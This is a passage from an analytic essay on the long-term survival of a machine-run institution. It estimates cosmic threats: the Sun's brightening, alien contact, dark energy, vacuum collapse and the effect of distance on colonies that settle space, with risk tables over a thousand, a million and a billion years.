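The Sun is slowly getting brighter. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional climate model to estimate how long land plants could survive. If rock weathering removes enough carbon dioxide to keep temperatures steady, most plants starve in about 1.35 billion years, though some hardy ones might last until 1.84 billion. If carbon dioxide stays constant, the heat kills all land plants within 1.87 billion years.

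Machines don't need plants, so the more relevant date is when water vapor traps so much heat that Earth loses its oceans. In climate models, this runaway greenhouse effect starts between 1.1 and 2.19 billion years from now.

The Sun's brightening is unusually easy to plan for because it happens slowly and on a roughly known schedule. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention sunshades, moving Earth to a wider orbit, and removing mass from the Sun to keep it from brightening. An arrangement could also move elsewhere.

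### Alien civilisations

Hanson expects any civilisation that dominates Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. His estimate is based on a model from Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. In the model, life must pass several very unlikely steps to produce an advanced civilisation. With six such steps, life on a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to complete them all. Most civilisations should then appear far in the future, on planets around long-lived stars, which makes humanity look surprisingly early.

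Hanson and colleagues explain this with a model in which new civilisations face a deadline. Some civilisations expand quickly and prevent new ones from arising in the regions they occupy, so a civilisation that finds an empty sky must have appeared before the expanding ones arrived. If the expanding civilisations spread slowly, astronomers should already see many of them. Astronomers see none, so Hanson and colleagues infer that these civilisations travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and estimate that humanity's descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

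Both the unlikely steps and the inference from an empty sky are open to dispute. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that the evolution of beings like humans may have been more predictable than the model assumes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without visibly changing whole galaxies, so an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is nearby. *AGI and Lock-in* cites another analysis that puts the first sighting of another civilization billions of years away.

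An arrangement could survive contact if defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, since each side could then keep what it already holds. MacAskill considers this plausible, though he notes that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage on Earth.

### The end of usable energy, and unknown physics

The second law of thermodynamics implies that usable energy will eventually run out, but not soon. Hanson and colleagues use a figure of about 20 trillion years for the lifetime of the longest-lived stars. Matter that can store information may not last forever either. *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* (2024) cites an earlier maximum lifetime of 10^1100 years for white dwarfs, the cores of dead stars, and argues that white dwarfs and neutron stars both decay in a finite time.

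Unknown physics could bring a much earlier end. In 2023, *AGI and Lock-in* noted that standard cosmology predicted no universe-wide disaster. Since then, galaxy surveys have suggested that dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion, may be changing. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fitted one possible model to such data. In their best fit, the universe stops expanding in about 11 billion years and collapses about 20 billion years from now, so an institution built to last a trillion years would get a fiftieth of that time.

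This is one model, and the evidence is unsettled. A 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy (Space Daily, *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars*, 2026). Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse a remote possibility. Even so, the dispute is a good reason not to be confident about trillion-year forecasts.

Another possibility is vacuum collapse, in which space changes to a different state and destroys ordinary matter. No known maintenance would help, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that this happens less than once in a billion years on average.

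### What settling space would change

Spreading to other stars would remove the danger from any single asteroid, eruption or solar storm, and end the arrangement's dependence on the Sun. It would also provide more fuel, which would delay the shortage of energy. It would not prevent the universe from collapsing, and it might bring contact with aliens sooner, though a larger civilisation could be better able to defend itself.

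Distance makes repair slower. Suppose two colonies each collapse once every 10,000 years on average, and either can rebuild the other. Neither news of a collapse nor help can travel faster than light.

| Distance between colonies | Average time to restore a lost colony | Average time until both are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Same planet | 1 day | 18 billion years |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 2.5 million years |
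| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 40,000 years |
| 50,000 light-years | 100,000 years | 15,500 years |

Without rebuilding, the pair would last 15,000 years on average, so colonies 50,000 light-years apart can hardly help each other, because help would take at least 50,000 years to arrive. The figure for colonies on the same planet assumes that no disaster strikes both at once, a risk that distance reduces. A chain of colonies, each a few light-years from the next, could spread widely and still repair each other fairly quickly.

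Distance also makes it harder to keep the same rules everywhere. A colony ten light-years from a central court would wait at least 20 years for an answer, so it would have to settle urgent questions itself. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that colonies could carry identical procedures for resolving differences when they meet. If those procedures failed, the colonies could become the kind of rivals the founders hoped to leave behind.

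The race to settle space could create a dominant power too. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that control of resources in space could give one group a billion times the energy of the sunlight reaching Earth. A temporary lead could then become permanent without a war. In about 150 billion years, cosmic expansion would put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach, according to *AGI and Lock-in*. An institution that controlled all of those nearby galaxies by then would never face outside rivals again.

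### Which threats matter over which period

The next table shows the chance that each event happens at least once, for an arrangement with no special precautions. The repeal row uses the invented 2% chance every 25 years, and the alien row uses an assumed average wait of a billion years.

| Event | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years | Can maintenance lower the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
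| Successful attack by opponents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly, but opponents respond |
| Lawful repeal | 55% | Nearly certain | Nearly certain | It should not |
| Natural catastrophe, at Ord's rate for humanity | 0.1% | 63% | Nearly certain | Yes |
| Earth becomes too hot | 0 | 0 | Close to the deadline | Yes, by shading Earth or leaving |
| Alien contact | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | It can only prepare |
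| Vacuum collapse | Below 1 in a million | Below 0.1% | Below 63% | No |

Over a thousand years, the main outside threats are opponents and repeal. Natural catastrophes are a small risk by comparison, except perhaps for solar storms, which should be expected and planned for in any arrangement run by machines.

Over a million years, natural catastrophes matter too. For the arrangement to have an even chance of lasting that long, its total hazard can be at most about 7 in 10 million a year, and Ord's estimate of humanity's natural extinction risk alone is higher than that. Independent power and spread-out sites would therefore be essential, but they would not be enough if a single successful attack by a rival in that time could end the arrangement.

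After a billion years, an arrangement confined to Earth would have little time left, and one that had spread into space might have met aliens. Usable energy would still last for trillions of years.
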